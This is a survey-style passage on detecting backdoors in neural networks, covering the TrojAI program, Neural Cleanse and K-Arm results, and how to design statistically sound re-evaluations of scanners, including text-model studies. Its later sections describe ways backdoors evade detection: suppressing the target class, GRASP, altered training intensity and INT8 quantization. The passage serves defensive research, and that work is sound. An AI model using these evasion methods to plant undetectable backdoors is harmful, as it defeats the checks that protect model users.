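BackdoorBench covers many attacks but contains almost no other scanners to compare with Neural Cleanse. TrojAI, a program of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran competing scanners on thousands of models over several years. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in 2019 and began it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes how it worked and what its organizers learned.

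IARPA paid several research teams to write scanners and let outsiders enter too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the entries on its own machines and shared the testing work with three other US institutions. The organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. They started with image classifiers and later added object detectors, language models, malware detectors and agents that navigate simulated worlds.

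### How a round works

Each round has separate sets of training, test and holdout models. NIST publishes the training models and labels the ones that have a backdoor. Entrants use these to build a scanner, package it with the software it needs, and submit it. NIST then runs it on the hidden test models, on a machine without internet access, and posts the score on a public leaderboard. Entrants can submit about every 12 hours, so they could tune a scanner to the test models by trial and error. To check for this, NIST runs selected entries on the holdout models.

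For each model, the scanner returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't have to name the target class or reconstruct the trigger. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, none of TrojAI's 27 tasks measured how well entrants reconstructed triggers. A TrojAI score therefore measures only how well a scanner identifies models with backdoors.

NIST also limited the running time. A scanner had 24 hours to process the test set of 100 models in round 1 and 144 in round 2, and 48 hours to process 288 models in each of rounds 3 and 4. That is an average of 864 seconds per model in round 1 and 600 seconds in the other three.

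### How cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes

In the early rounds, NIST ranked entries by their average cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the scanner's probability, the score for one model is

−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. A scanner that assigns a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored scores 2.3, and one that assigns 0.999 scores 6.9. Both would wrongly flag the model at a threshold of 0.5, but the second scanner's score is three times as high.

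Always answering 0.5 earns about 0.69, and NIST set the pass mark at half of that, 0.345. Suppose scanner A judges 95 of 100 models correctly, and scanner B judges 90 correctly. A always gives the class it chose a probability of 0.999, and B always gives it 0.9. Their averages are

A: (95 · 0.001 + 5 · 6.908) / 100 = 0.346

B: (90 · 0.105 + 10 · 2.303) / 100 = 0.325

Scanner A narrowly fails and scanner B passes, although A makes half as many mistakes. A scanner that always reports the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, has to be right about 89% of the time to pass.

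Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities to avoid values close to 0 or 1. In round 11, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966, so most of the gain came from adjusting the reported confidence. In a malware round, the entry with the best cross-entropy (0.147) gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92 and had an AUC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team had a higher AUC (0.992) but a worse cross-entropy (0.244). NIST eventually made AUC the main metric because cross-entropy depended so heavily on reported confidence.

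### The image-classification rounds

Five detection rounds used image classifiers. In the early ones, each image showed a shape like a traffic sign pasted onto a street photograph. The trigger was either a polygon, such as a small red patch, or an Instagram-style filter that recolored the whole image. Some triggers worked on every class, while others worked only on one source class, in one part of the image or in one color. A model could contain up to four triggers.

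For backdoors with a single source class, the organizers often also stamped the trigger on correctly labeled images from other classes. In the CSO tests on CIFAR-10, this technique roughly halved Neural Cleanse's detection rate for patches.

The table gives the number of models per round and the results Reese and colleagues list for three teams' trigger-inversion entries. Each result is an AUC followed by a cross-entropy.

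| Round | Training / test / holdout models | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 0.91, 0.30 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | 0.91, 0.34 | 0.88, 0.47 | 0.71, 6.19 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.91, 0.37 | 0.65, 1.54 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 0.90, 0.32 | 0.93, 0.34 | 0.61, 1.35 |
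| 11 (September 2022) | 288 / 216 / 216 | Not listed | 0.86, 0.48 | Not listed |

The first four rounds mixed many network architectures. Round 11 used three: MobileNet v2, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

AUC and cross-entropy can disagree widely. In round 2, Indiana had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 was about nine times the loss from answering 0.5 every time.

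The best trigger-inversion entries reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds, so they still ranked the clean model as more suspicious in 7% to 9% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored model. Small differences between teams mean little because, by the standard approximation, an AUC of 0.90 measured on 144 clean and 144 backdoored models has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.04. With 50 of each, the margin is about ±0.06.

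These entries also did more than compare mask sizes. One of SRI's methods, TopoTrigger, searches for several different triggers per model and penalizes triggers that break into scattered pieces. It then feeds their shape, color and success rate to a neural network trained on the published models. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so its performance depends partly on having labeled examples.

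### Neural Cleanse against K-Arm

The best evidence on how unmodified Neural Cleanse performs on these models comes from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). K-Arm, the Purdue scanner, uses the same mask-and-pattern search as Neural Cleanse but divides its time differently.

To also look for backdoors with a single source class, Neural Cleanse has to search every ordered pair of classes in addition to each target class. A model with 23 classes then needs 23 + 23 · 22 = 529 searches. A 600-second limit leaves about 1.1 seconds for each.

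K-Arm borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. Each class or pair of classes is an "arm". The scanner works in four steps:

1. It discards unpromising arms. For a trigger that works on every class, it keeps a class only if the model ranks it among its top 25% of classes on at least 65% of the clean images. Training on stamped images tends to leave a slight preference for the target class even when the trigger is absent.
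2. It runs every remaining search for two short rounds.
3. It repeatedly picks one arm to continue. In 70% of cases it takes the arm whose mask is small or has shrunk quickly, and in the other 30% it picks at random, so a slow starter still gets a chance.
4. When time runs out or a mask is small enough, it flags the model if the smallest mask is below 300. The mask has a separate value for each color channel, so 300 amounts to 100 fully covered pixels.

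K-Arm's last step replaces Neural Cleanse's outlier test with a fixed threshold. It therefore doesn't need many clean classes for comparison, but someone must choose the threshold for each kind of model.

K-Arm adds a symmetry check for pairs of classes. If two classes look alike, a small pattern can turn the first into the second, and another small pattern can usually do the reverse. A planted backdoor normally works in only one direction, so the scanner searches for a pattern in both directions and favors pairs where one is much easier to find.

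Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 3,231 training models from rounds 1 to 4. They left out the models with filter triggers because some of the older scanners can't handle them. The table gives the AUC and the average number of seconds per model.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73, 624 s | Over 30,000 s | Over 30,000 s | Over 30,000 s |
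| Neural Cleanse with early selection of classes | 0.72, 508 s | 0.54, 3,708 s | 0.61, 3,483 s | 0.55, 3,210 s |
| TABOR | 0.81, 1,142 s | 0.59, over 32,000 s | 0.57, over 30,000 s | 0.55, over 35,000 s |
| ABS | 0.70, 543 s | 0.57, 1,527 s | 0.56, 1,435 s | 0.55, 525 s |
| K-Arm, scheduling only | 0.90, 276 s | 0.77, 1,957 s | 0.80, 1,740 s | 0.81, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry check | Not reported | 0.89, 341 s | 0.91, 291 s | 0.89, 204 s |

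The only direct comparison between K-Arm and the full Neural Cleanse scan is in round 1, where K-Arm had an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%, and Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.73 and an accuracy of 72%. In the other rounds Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours per model, and its scores are blank in the table of results. In the text, however, Shen and colleagues report that it was 57% accurate in rounds 2 to 4. Their headline claim that K-Arm is 31% more accurate must depend partly on that figure, because the gap in round 1 was only 18 percentage points.

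Accuracy is also a poor guide on these models. The first four rounds had 4,119 training models, about half of them clean. If the models with filter backdoors are removed, roughly 64% of the rest are clean, so a scanner that labeled every model clean would be right about that often. In round 4, ABS had an accuracy of 79% but an AUC of 0.55.

On the hidden test models, K-Arm had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds. It ranked first in two and second in the other two, and it met the pass mark in three. These results include the filter triggers. Neural Cleanse timed out in every round. That is surprising for round 1, since 100 models at 624 seconds each would take about 17 hours, well under the limit. Shen and colleagues don't explain the timeout, though they timed their own runs on a different GPU.

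ABS also did badly on the hidden models, with AUCs of 0.70, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.48, although its original paper had reported a detection rate of over 90% in most cases. K-Arm and ABS share four authors, so unfamiliarity with the method can't explain the drop. In one round 1 model, ABS's analysis ranked the neuron that carried the backdoor 134th and passed only the top ten on to the search.

Tuning may explain some of K-Arm's lead over Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues chose K-Arm's settings on 40 labeled models from round 2, trying five values for the size limit alone, and report no similar tuning for Neural Cleanse. They did give both methods the same stopping rule and optimizer settings. K-Arm's results on hidden models show that its settings weren't merely fitted to the training models, but leave open how well a tuned Neural Cleanse could have done in round 1.

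The symmetry check raised K-Arm's AUC by 0.10 to 0.13 in the later rounds, and K-Arm would not have reached the pass mark there without it. Many clean TrojAI models had natural trojans, small patterns that turn one sign into a similar one, and an exhaustive search like Neural Cleanse's finds more of them. Consistent with this, Reese and colleagues report that EX-RAY, the filter for natural triggers, improves Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

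Shen and colleagues also took 100 backdoored models from each competition round and tracked how often the true target class had the smallest mask. After the two warm-up rounds, it did in only 60% to 70% of models, which explains why selecting classes early did so badly. With longer searches, the share leveled off at about 90%, so even after the full search, another class had the smallest mask in about a tenth of models.

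### Scanners that learn from other models

Trigger inversion competed with scanners that learn from the published training sets to tell clean models from backdoored ones. An early example, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), learns a set of input patterns and classifies models by how they respond to them. Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 models from round 1, and it reached an AUC of only 0.59 on that round's hidden models. They couldn't run it on later rounds because it doesn't handle models with different structures.

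Later entries examined the models' weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the weights of the published models. The method treats each weight as a separate feature, keeps about 1,000 of the most informative ones, and never runs an image through the model. It was tested only on rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture. The table compares the method's AUC at its standard settings with the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for each round.

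| Round | Task | Training models / architectures | Linear weight classifier | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 / 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 / 3 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 / 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The simple classifier won easily in round 11 but was no better than chance in round 13, where none of its seven configurations exceeded 0.56. It succeeded partly because the organizers built some models by retraining a published network. The weights of the retrained copies stay close to the original's, so a classifier can use the differences. Models trained from scratch have very different weights, which makes them harder to compare but hardly affects trigger inversion.

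That can't be the whole explanation, because the object-detection rounds also began with published networks. The Purdue team suggests that round 10 favored learned classifiers because it used a single dataset and two architectures, while round 13 mixed several datasets. Round 13 also had about 40 training models per architecture, compared with 96 in round 11.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger in the later rounds, and that weight analysis works best on small models with plenty of labeled examples. Scanner operators rarely have such examples. Neural Cleanse doesn't need them, so it compares less favorably with learned classifiers in a competition than it would in practice.

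### Moving a scanner to another round

The organizers ran each entry from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used the same task and similar images, so this was a mild test of generalization. Most scanners did clearly worse on rounds other than their own. The round 2 entries from the group that included Purdue did well on round 2, generalized slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. Their round 3 entries still worked on round 2 but not on round 4. Some of their round 4 entries did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3.

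Other teams' scanners didn't generalize in the same way. SRI's entries did well on round 4 but carried over poorly to rounds 2 and 3. The results appear as heat maps of cross-entropy, which also penalizes badly calibrated confidence, so some of the losses may come from miscalibration rather than worse ranking.

A second experiment compared each round 4 entry's scores on the training, test and holdout models. Scores were often better on the training models, as expected when a scanner overfits. One team's second to fourth entries did very well on the training models and badly on the hidden test and holdout models. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the entrants don't seem to have worked out the test answers through repeated submissions.

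### Which models the scanners misjudged

NIST also looked for model properties that make scanners fail. For each good scanner (usually an AUC above 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5), the analysts trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the scanner would classify it correctly. They then calculated how much each property shifted the prediction.

In round 4, 14 scanners from two teams qualified. Their accuracy shifted by an average of only 0.5 percentage points with the network architecture and 0.9 points with the background photographs, but by 5.4 points with the number of classes and 8.4 points with the share of training images containing the trigger. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on the direction of that last effect. They write in their discussion that backdoors with more triggered images were harder to detect, but list lower shares as harder in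 their summary of the round. BackdoorBench found that Neural Cleanse's detection rate rose with the poisoning ratio.

In round 11, 96 scanners from six teams qualified, and the differences were larger:

- Accuracy on backdoored models without a filter trigger was more than 20% lower, so filters were easier to detect than polygons for these scanners. That is the opposite of what one would expect from Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patches.
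- On models with fewer than 15 classes, accuracy was 76%, compared with 87% on the rest.
- One team's accuracy was 95% on ResNet-50 models, 77% on vision transformers and 67% on MobileNet v2 models.

The last result fits poorly with the general conclusion that scanners are "often insensitive" to well-known architectures, but an average over all teams can hide a large effect on one team.

A wider weakness of the analysis, as its authors point out, is that it covers few of the possible models. They estimate that the settings they could control in round 4 allow about 900 million different models, and they examined about 300. Some findings also reversed between rounds. In round 4, for example, backdoored models with low accuracy on triggered images were harder to detect, while in round 11 those with high accuracy were harder.

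### Sensitivity to the scanner's own settings

To study the scanners' settings, NIST asked entrants to list each adjustable parameter and its valid range. Its software could then rerun an entry many times across those ranges on the original round's models. The analysts chose methods that divide the variation in a scanner's output among its parameters. One of them, the Sobol method, gives each parameter a first-order index, which is the share of the variance it explains alone, and a total index, which also includes its interactions with other parameters.

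The distinction matters for anyone tuning Neural Cleanse. Suppose a scanner has two learning rates and two starting values of λ, with these detection accuracies:

| | Small λ | Large λ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 90% | 60% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 60% | 90% |

The average is 75% for each learning rate and for each λ, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total indices are 1, because the results depend entirely on the combination of the two settings. A researcher who reported only the average effect of each setting would conclude that neither matters. Varying λ at a single learning rate, as Guo and colleagues did for Neural Cleanse on a traffic-sign model, can't show whether the effect changes at another learning rate.

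The drawback is the compute time, because each combination of settings requires a full scan of the test models, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. A scanner that takes ten minutes per model would need 200 days on one GPU to run 100 combinations on 288 models.

### Natural trojans and weak backdoors

False alarms were a major problem throughout the program, and teams had to write filters to remove them. The organizers tried to reduce natural trojans by training the models to resist adversarial examples and by leaving out models with low accuracy. Two chapters of the final report cover natural trojans, one in conventional networks and one in language models. For conventional networks, the researchers looked for candidate vulnerabilities and then probed them with patch attacks. Reese and colleagues conclude that attackers could exploit natural trojans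 much like planted ones.

Adversarial training seems to have affected how easily scanners detected backdoored models. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the testing institutions, used software that searches for causal links in data to compare the properties of backdoored models with the scores scanners gave them. In round 4 and in a language round, it found a possible link between adversarial training and the best entry's scores. Studies of natural trojans also found that adversarial training had an influence. The effect in round 4 looks small and isn't a steady trend, since models with the middle level of adversarial training were easier to detect than those with the lowest or highest level.

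The researchers suggest that adversarial training may make real triggers harder to reconstruct. They cite the paper that introduced the WaNet attack, where training with extra perturbed images led Neural Cleanse to reconstruct larger triggers that stood out less. If they are right, a benchmark whose clean models have few natural trojans may also have backdoors that are harder to find.

The best evidence for image classifiers is the round 4 analysis, which found that backdoors that worked less reliably were harder to detect. Accuracy on triggered images, a rough measure of that reliability, shifted detection accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the Purdue group's scanners and by 7.8 points for SRI's. The final report has a separate study of backdoors with a low attack success rate, but it covers a question-answering round and a language-model round.

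### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS was smaller. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, 18 teams took part in its detection track and only 5 in the track on identifying the target class and locating the trigger. Entrants in the detection track received 250 training models for each of four datasets, half of them with a backdoor. The organizers trained the models from random starting weights.

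This makes them a useful test of the linear weight classifier. Two networks trained from different starting points can learn the same features in different neurons, so the weight in a given position may serve a different function in each. Sorting the weights within each layer removes the arbitrary order but also discards their positions. Reese and colleagues give the AUC with and without sorting, measured on a tenth of the training models because the test models' labels aren't public.

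| Dataset | Network | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5-layer convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

In TrojAI's round 11, sorting had the opposite effect, lowering the AUC for ResNet models from 1.00 to 0.80. A method that does very well in one competition can therefore need different preprocessing in the next. Each AUC in the table is an average over several trials, with only 25 models per trial.

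### What a competition can and cannot establish

Researchers who propose a scanner usually also train the test models, choose the settings and run the rival methods. TrojAI avoided this problem because NIST chose the test models, kept them hidden and ran every entry without help from its inventors. This also tested whether the software worked unattended. The test sets contained 100 to 288 models per image round, about half of them backdoored, whereas the original Neural Cleanse experiment had six backdoored models and five distinct clean ones.

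Unlike an operator, the entrants had up to 1,104 labeled models from the same source as the test set and knew that about half of the hidden models had a backdoor. If an operator expects one model in a hundred to have a backdoor, the probabilities from the entrants' scanners would be far too high. The experiments across rounds show how much performance scanners can lose when only the source of the models changes.

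The competition also didn't test attacks designed to evade the entrants' scanners. The triggers were fixed before the entrants built their scanners, and the image rounds used only polygons and filters. Shen and colleagues attacked K-Arm's screening step by training CIFAR-10 models to suppress the target class on clean images. As they strengthened the attack, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and then to 40%, while the models' classification accuracy fell from 80% to 71% and then to 66%. A team at Indiana University developed GRASP, which changes how sharply a model reacts near the trigger to make the trigger harder to find by gradient search. Reese and colleagues report that it evades trigger inversion and remains effective against other defenses.

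Time limits also affect the rankings. A method that needs an hour per model fails in TrojAI even if it would be accurate, although an operator with one important model to check might be willing to wait. Neural Cleanse timed out in rounds 2 to 4 because it was too slow for models with many class pairs, so those timeouts do not show what it would have found with enough time.

Even the archived entries can be hard to reuse. NIST tried to run scanners from the earlier image rounds on the models from round 11, to measure progress over the 18 months between them. This failed because PyTorch had changed and the old scanners could not load the new models.

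## Designing a re-evaluation that can confirm or refute a claimed detection rate

The claim that a scanner "flags 95% of backdoored models" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the dataset, network, trigger, attack success rate (ASR) and threshold, or whether flagging the wrong class counts as a detection. An evaluator should settle these points first and decide which lower rate would refute the claim, because the number of models needed depends on that rate. The examples below test a claim of 95% against a true rate of 85%.

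### Reproduce a published example first

The first scan should be of a model with published scores, to catch faults in the evaluators' own copy of the scanner. For Neural Cleanse, that is the sample traffic-sign model, which has an index of 3.652. If the median and the MAD match the published values but the index doesn't, the scoring code is at fault. If the median is far from 64, the search or the preprocessing is probably wrong. Small differences are normal because searches usually start from random masks.

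Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, took the same precaution with text models. They ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion adapted to words, and the Meta Classifier learns from the weight statistics of other models. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two caught 69% each. These results make a broken installation an unlikely reason for the collapse in detection in their main experiment.

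### Admit only backdoors that work

Before scanning each backdoored model, the evaluators should compare its clean accuracy with that of a clean model and measure its ASR on images from outside the target class. Yan and colleagues stopped their default training once the ASR reached 70%. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025), a study of scanners on compressed models, required an ASR above 95% and a clean accuracy above 85%. For a claim about Neural Cleanse, 95% is the natural ASR threshold, since Wang and colleagues trained their own BadNets models to that level.

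Without a minimum attack success rate (ASR), failed attacks count as missed detections. A plot of anomaly index against ASR makes it easy to see that these misses are concentrated among the models with the lowest ASR. NIST told TrojAI entrants that a software bug had left four round 1 models without a trigger even though they were labeled as poisoned. Two were in the 100-model test set. About 50 test models were labeled as backdoored, so a perfect scanner would have appeared to miss two of them, for a detection rate of 96%.

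Evaluators should publish the number of models they reject, because a detection rate measured only on models above an acceptance threshold doesn't measure detection of backdoors below it. They should also be careful when reusing models that others left out. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection of leftover models mixes spare models with ones that missed the release criteria for accuracy or ASR, and NIST advises users to check each model's metadata. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the collection has 28,235 models, more than the official rounds contain in total.

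### Train clean models with the same recipe

Each backdoored model needs a clean counterpart with the same network architecture, training images, learning rate and number of epochs. If the clean models were trained differently, a scanner may separate the two groups by their training differences rather than by the backdoor. Its detection rate would then look excellent, but it would also flag clean models trained the same way as the backdoored ones.

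However, testing only clean models trained with a single recipe can hide false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner for language models that compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. The researchers measured its false positive rate only on models trained with one recipe. When they trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the scanner flagged two of them, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size cut the false alarms from two to none among six clean models, and the scanner still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The easiest protection is to test a second group of clean models with varied learning rates and training lengths.

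Clean models are usually scarcer than backdoored ones. For *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), researchers trained 4,320 image classifiers with ordinary all-to-one backdoors, on four datasets and 12 architectures, but only 382 clean ones. A false positive rate for one architecture on one dataset is based on far fewer clean models. The smaller version of their benchmark has 11 clean CIFAR-10 models per architecture, and a scanner that flags none of the 11 could still have a false positive rate of up to 28%.

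### Work out how many models the test needs

Suppose a scanner flags 45 of 50 backdoored models. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for proportions, and it behaves well near 0% and 100%. For an observed rate p from n models it is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this gives (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. The interval contains both 85% and 95%, so the experiment can't decide between them. (The exact method behind the six-of-six interval gives nearly the same answer, 78% to 97%.)

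Evaluators can decide in advance how many misses will lead them to reject the claim, then use the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one.

| Backdoored models | Reject the 95% claim at | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 95% | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 or more misses | 3.3% | 22% |
| 20 | 4 or more misses | 1.6% | 35% |
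| 50 | 6 or more misses | 3.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 or more misses | 2.8% | 94% |

Fifty models are barely enough to refute an inflated claim, while 100 make confirming or refuting a claim fairly reliable. The same table applies to clean models if false alarms replace misses, so 100 clean models are enough to distinguish a 5% false positive rate from 15%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes at least 72 clean models with no false alarms.

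Comparing two scanners takes more models, because both rates are uncertain. If each scanner gets its own set of models, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.95 · 0.05 + 0.85 · 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 137

so about 140 backdoored models per scanner. Running both scanners on the same models is cheaper. If the better scanner catches everything that the other one does, about 77 models are enough. If their misses are unrelated, the number is again about 140.

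These figures assume independent models. Five scans of one model, or five models fine-tuned from one parent, provide less information than five independently trained models. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4 · 0.5 = 3. In that case, 50 results count as about 17.

Compute time often limits the sample size. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, even simpler models such as image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100 GPU, so training 100 backdoored and 100 clean ones would take 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Neural Cleanse needed 6 hours to scan one 50-class model. At that speed, scanning 200 models once would take another 1,200 hours, or 50 days on one GPU. Small CIFAR-10 networks are much faster to scan, at about half an hour each in TrojanZoo.

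### Tune on one set, then freeze the settings

The evaluators should divide the models into a tuning set and a test set before the first scan. They can use the tuning set to choose λ, the learning rate, the optimization budget and, if they calibrate it, the threshold. They then freeze these settings and scan the test set once. Models that share a parent network belong in the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of models that the evaluators tuned on. Every scanner in a comparison should get the same number of trial configurations.

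Tuning a scanner on the test models produces a detection rate that falls on new models. In a milder version of this problem, the scanner still catches the backdoored models, but by a smaller margin. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, the language model used to develop the scanner, but only 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold on another model, Qwen. The detection rate alone would not show that the scanner came closer to missing some of the Qwen models.

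Freezing also rules out manual intervention, such as restarting a stuck search for one suspicious class. NIST ran the TrojAI entries itself partly to prevent this. A re-evaluation can do the same with little effort by packaging the scanner so that one command runs the whole test unattended.

Very small gains from tuning are not worth pursuing. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) lists holdout results with 95% confidence intervals. Two entries from the team IceTorch had cross-entropies of 0.225 and 0.233, with intervals of roughly ±0.1 and ±0.08, if the listed figures are half-widths. An evaluator who chose a setting because of such a small gap would be fitting noise.

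### Change one factor at a time

The first test should copy the original paper's conditions, because a low rate on another network or trigger refutes only the wider claim that the method generalizes. Each later test should change one condition and keep the rest. Changes to the scanner can reuse the same models, but changes to the network, trigger or poisoning ratio require new ones. The number of clean images is a good condition to vary early. In *CLIP-Inspector*, limiting the scanner to 500 images lowered the success rate of its reconstructed triggers by 5% to 10%, and limiting it to 100 lowered it by 50% to 60%.

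If several conditions change together, the results can't show which one mattered. In round 4 of TrojAI, the amounts of simulated fog and rain in the images seemed to affect detection, but the organizers had not controlled either and most models had low values, so the analysts drew no conclusion. The organizers controlled both in round 11, and the effect was small. Accuracy was 86.7% with little fog and 83.9% with more.

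Testing factors one at a time misses interactions, so a reasonable compromise is to vary each factor alone first and then test every combination of settings for the two that mattered most.

#### The training-intensity study

Yan and colleagues show how much one neglected factor can matter. They kept the detectors, datasets and triggers fixed and varied only how intensively the language model learned the backdoor:

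- Moderate training, the default, used a 3% poisoning ratio and a learning rate of 0.00001, and stopped when the ASR reached 70%.
- Conservative training cut the poisoning ratio to 0.5%, halved the learning rate and stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training kept the 3% ratio but used five times the default learning rate and continued to epoch 200.

In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector tested on RoBERTa-Base, a language model, both departures from the default made the backdoors harder to detect. On a hate-speech dataset, the Meta Classifier's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught on other networks.

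| Network and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base, Meta Classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, Meta Classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Meta Classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

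The average ASR and clean accuracy were both above 90% in every cell, so weak backdoors don't explain the drop, and requiring models to meet a minimum ASR and clean accuracy would not have prevented it.

Yan and colleagues investigated why trigger inversion failed by measuring the model's loss around the true trigger. The loss at the trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the true trigger might still not identify it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the loss surface around the trigger had almost no gradient for the search to follow.

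These results are for text models, where a trigger is a word, a sentence or a grammatical structure. The figures can't be carried over to image patches, but the same design could be used. An evaluator could train models with the same BadNets attack at three training intensities and scan them with Neural Cleanse. In BackdoorBench, Neural Cleanse caught fewer of the working backdoors at low poisoning ratios, which suggests that conservative training would make a difference for image models too.

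A replication should close two gaps in the study. Each training intensity changes at least two settings, so we can't tell whether the learning rate, the poisoning ratio or the training length caused the drop in detection. The study also compares intensities only on backdoored models, so we don't know how training clean models at the same intensities affects false alarms.

### Scan the model that people will use

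Most evaluations scan a network in the 32-bit floating-point format (FP32) used to train it. Many networks in use have been quantized, meaning their weights were rounded to 8-bit or 4-bit integers (INT8 or INT4) to save memory and time. In December 2025, Pandey and Ye tested Neural Cleanse and four other defenses before and after quantization. They used two backdoored ResNet-18 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, each with a white 3 by 3 pixel BadNets trigger.

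| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FP32 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Flagged |
| CIFAR-10 | INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | INT4 (simulated) | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| GTSRB | FP32 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Flagged |
| GTSRB | INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| GTSRB | INT4 (simulated) | 95.6% | 99.3% | Flagged |

Pandey and Ye report that INT8 quantization cut the detection rate of all five defenses to zero while the backdoors still worked on more than 99% of images. Four of the defenses had detected nothing at FP32 either, so the drop comes entirely from Neural Cleanse, which went from detecting two out of two models to none. Two models are too few to establish a rate, since the exact 95% interval is 16% to 100% at FP32 and 0% to 84% at INT8. The study also includes no clean models. The INT4 miss on CIFAR-10 means little because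 the model's clean accuracy was 52.7%, which is too low to be useful and fails the study's own criterion for including models.

The INT8 result looks more like a broken search than a hidden backdoor. On CIFAR-10, all ten classes ended with the same mask size, 27.9, and the MAD was zero. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which they think distorts the loss surface. A simpler explanation may be missing gradients. According to PyTorch's *Quantization* documentation, quantized operations support only the forward pass, so they return no gradients. The mode that Pandey and Ye used quantizes linear layers but not convolutions, and a ResNet's last layer is linear. If that layer blocks the gradient of the classification loss, only the size penalty still acts on the mask, and it is the same for every class. Checking whether the reconstructed triggers worked would settle whether the search failed.

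Even the FP32 search seems to have stopped early. On CIFAR-10, the target class's mask had a size of 215.6, but a mask covering just the attacker's nine-pixel trigger would have a size of 9, or 27 if the norm sums over three color channels. Reproducing a published example first might have exposed this.

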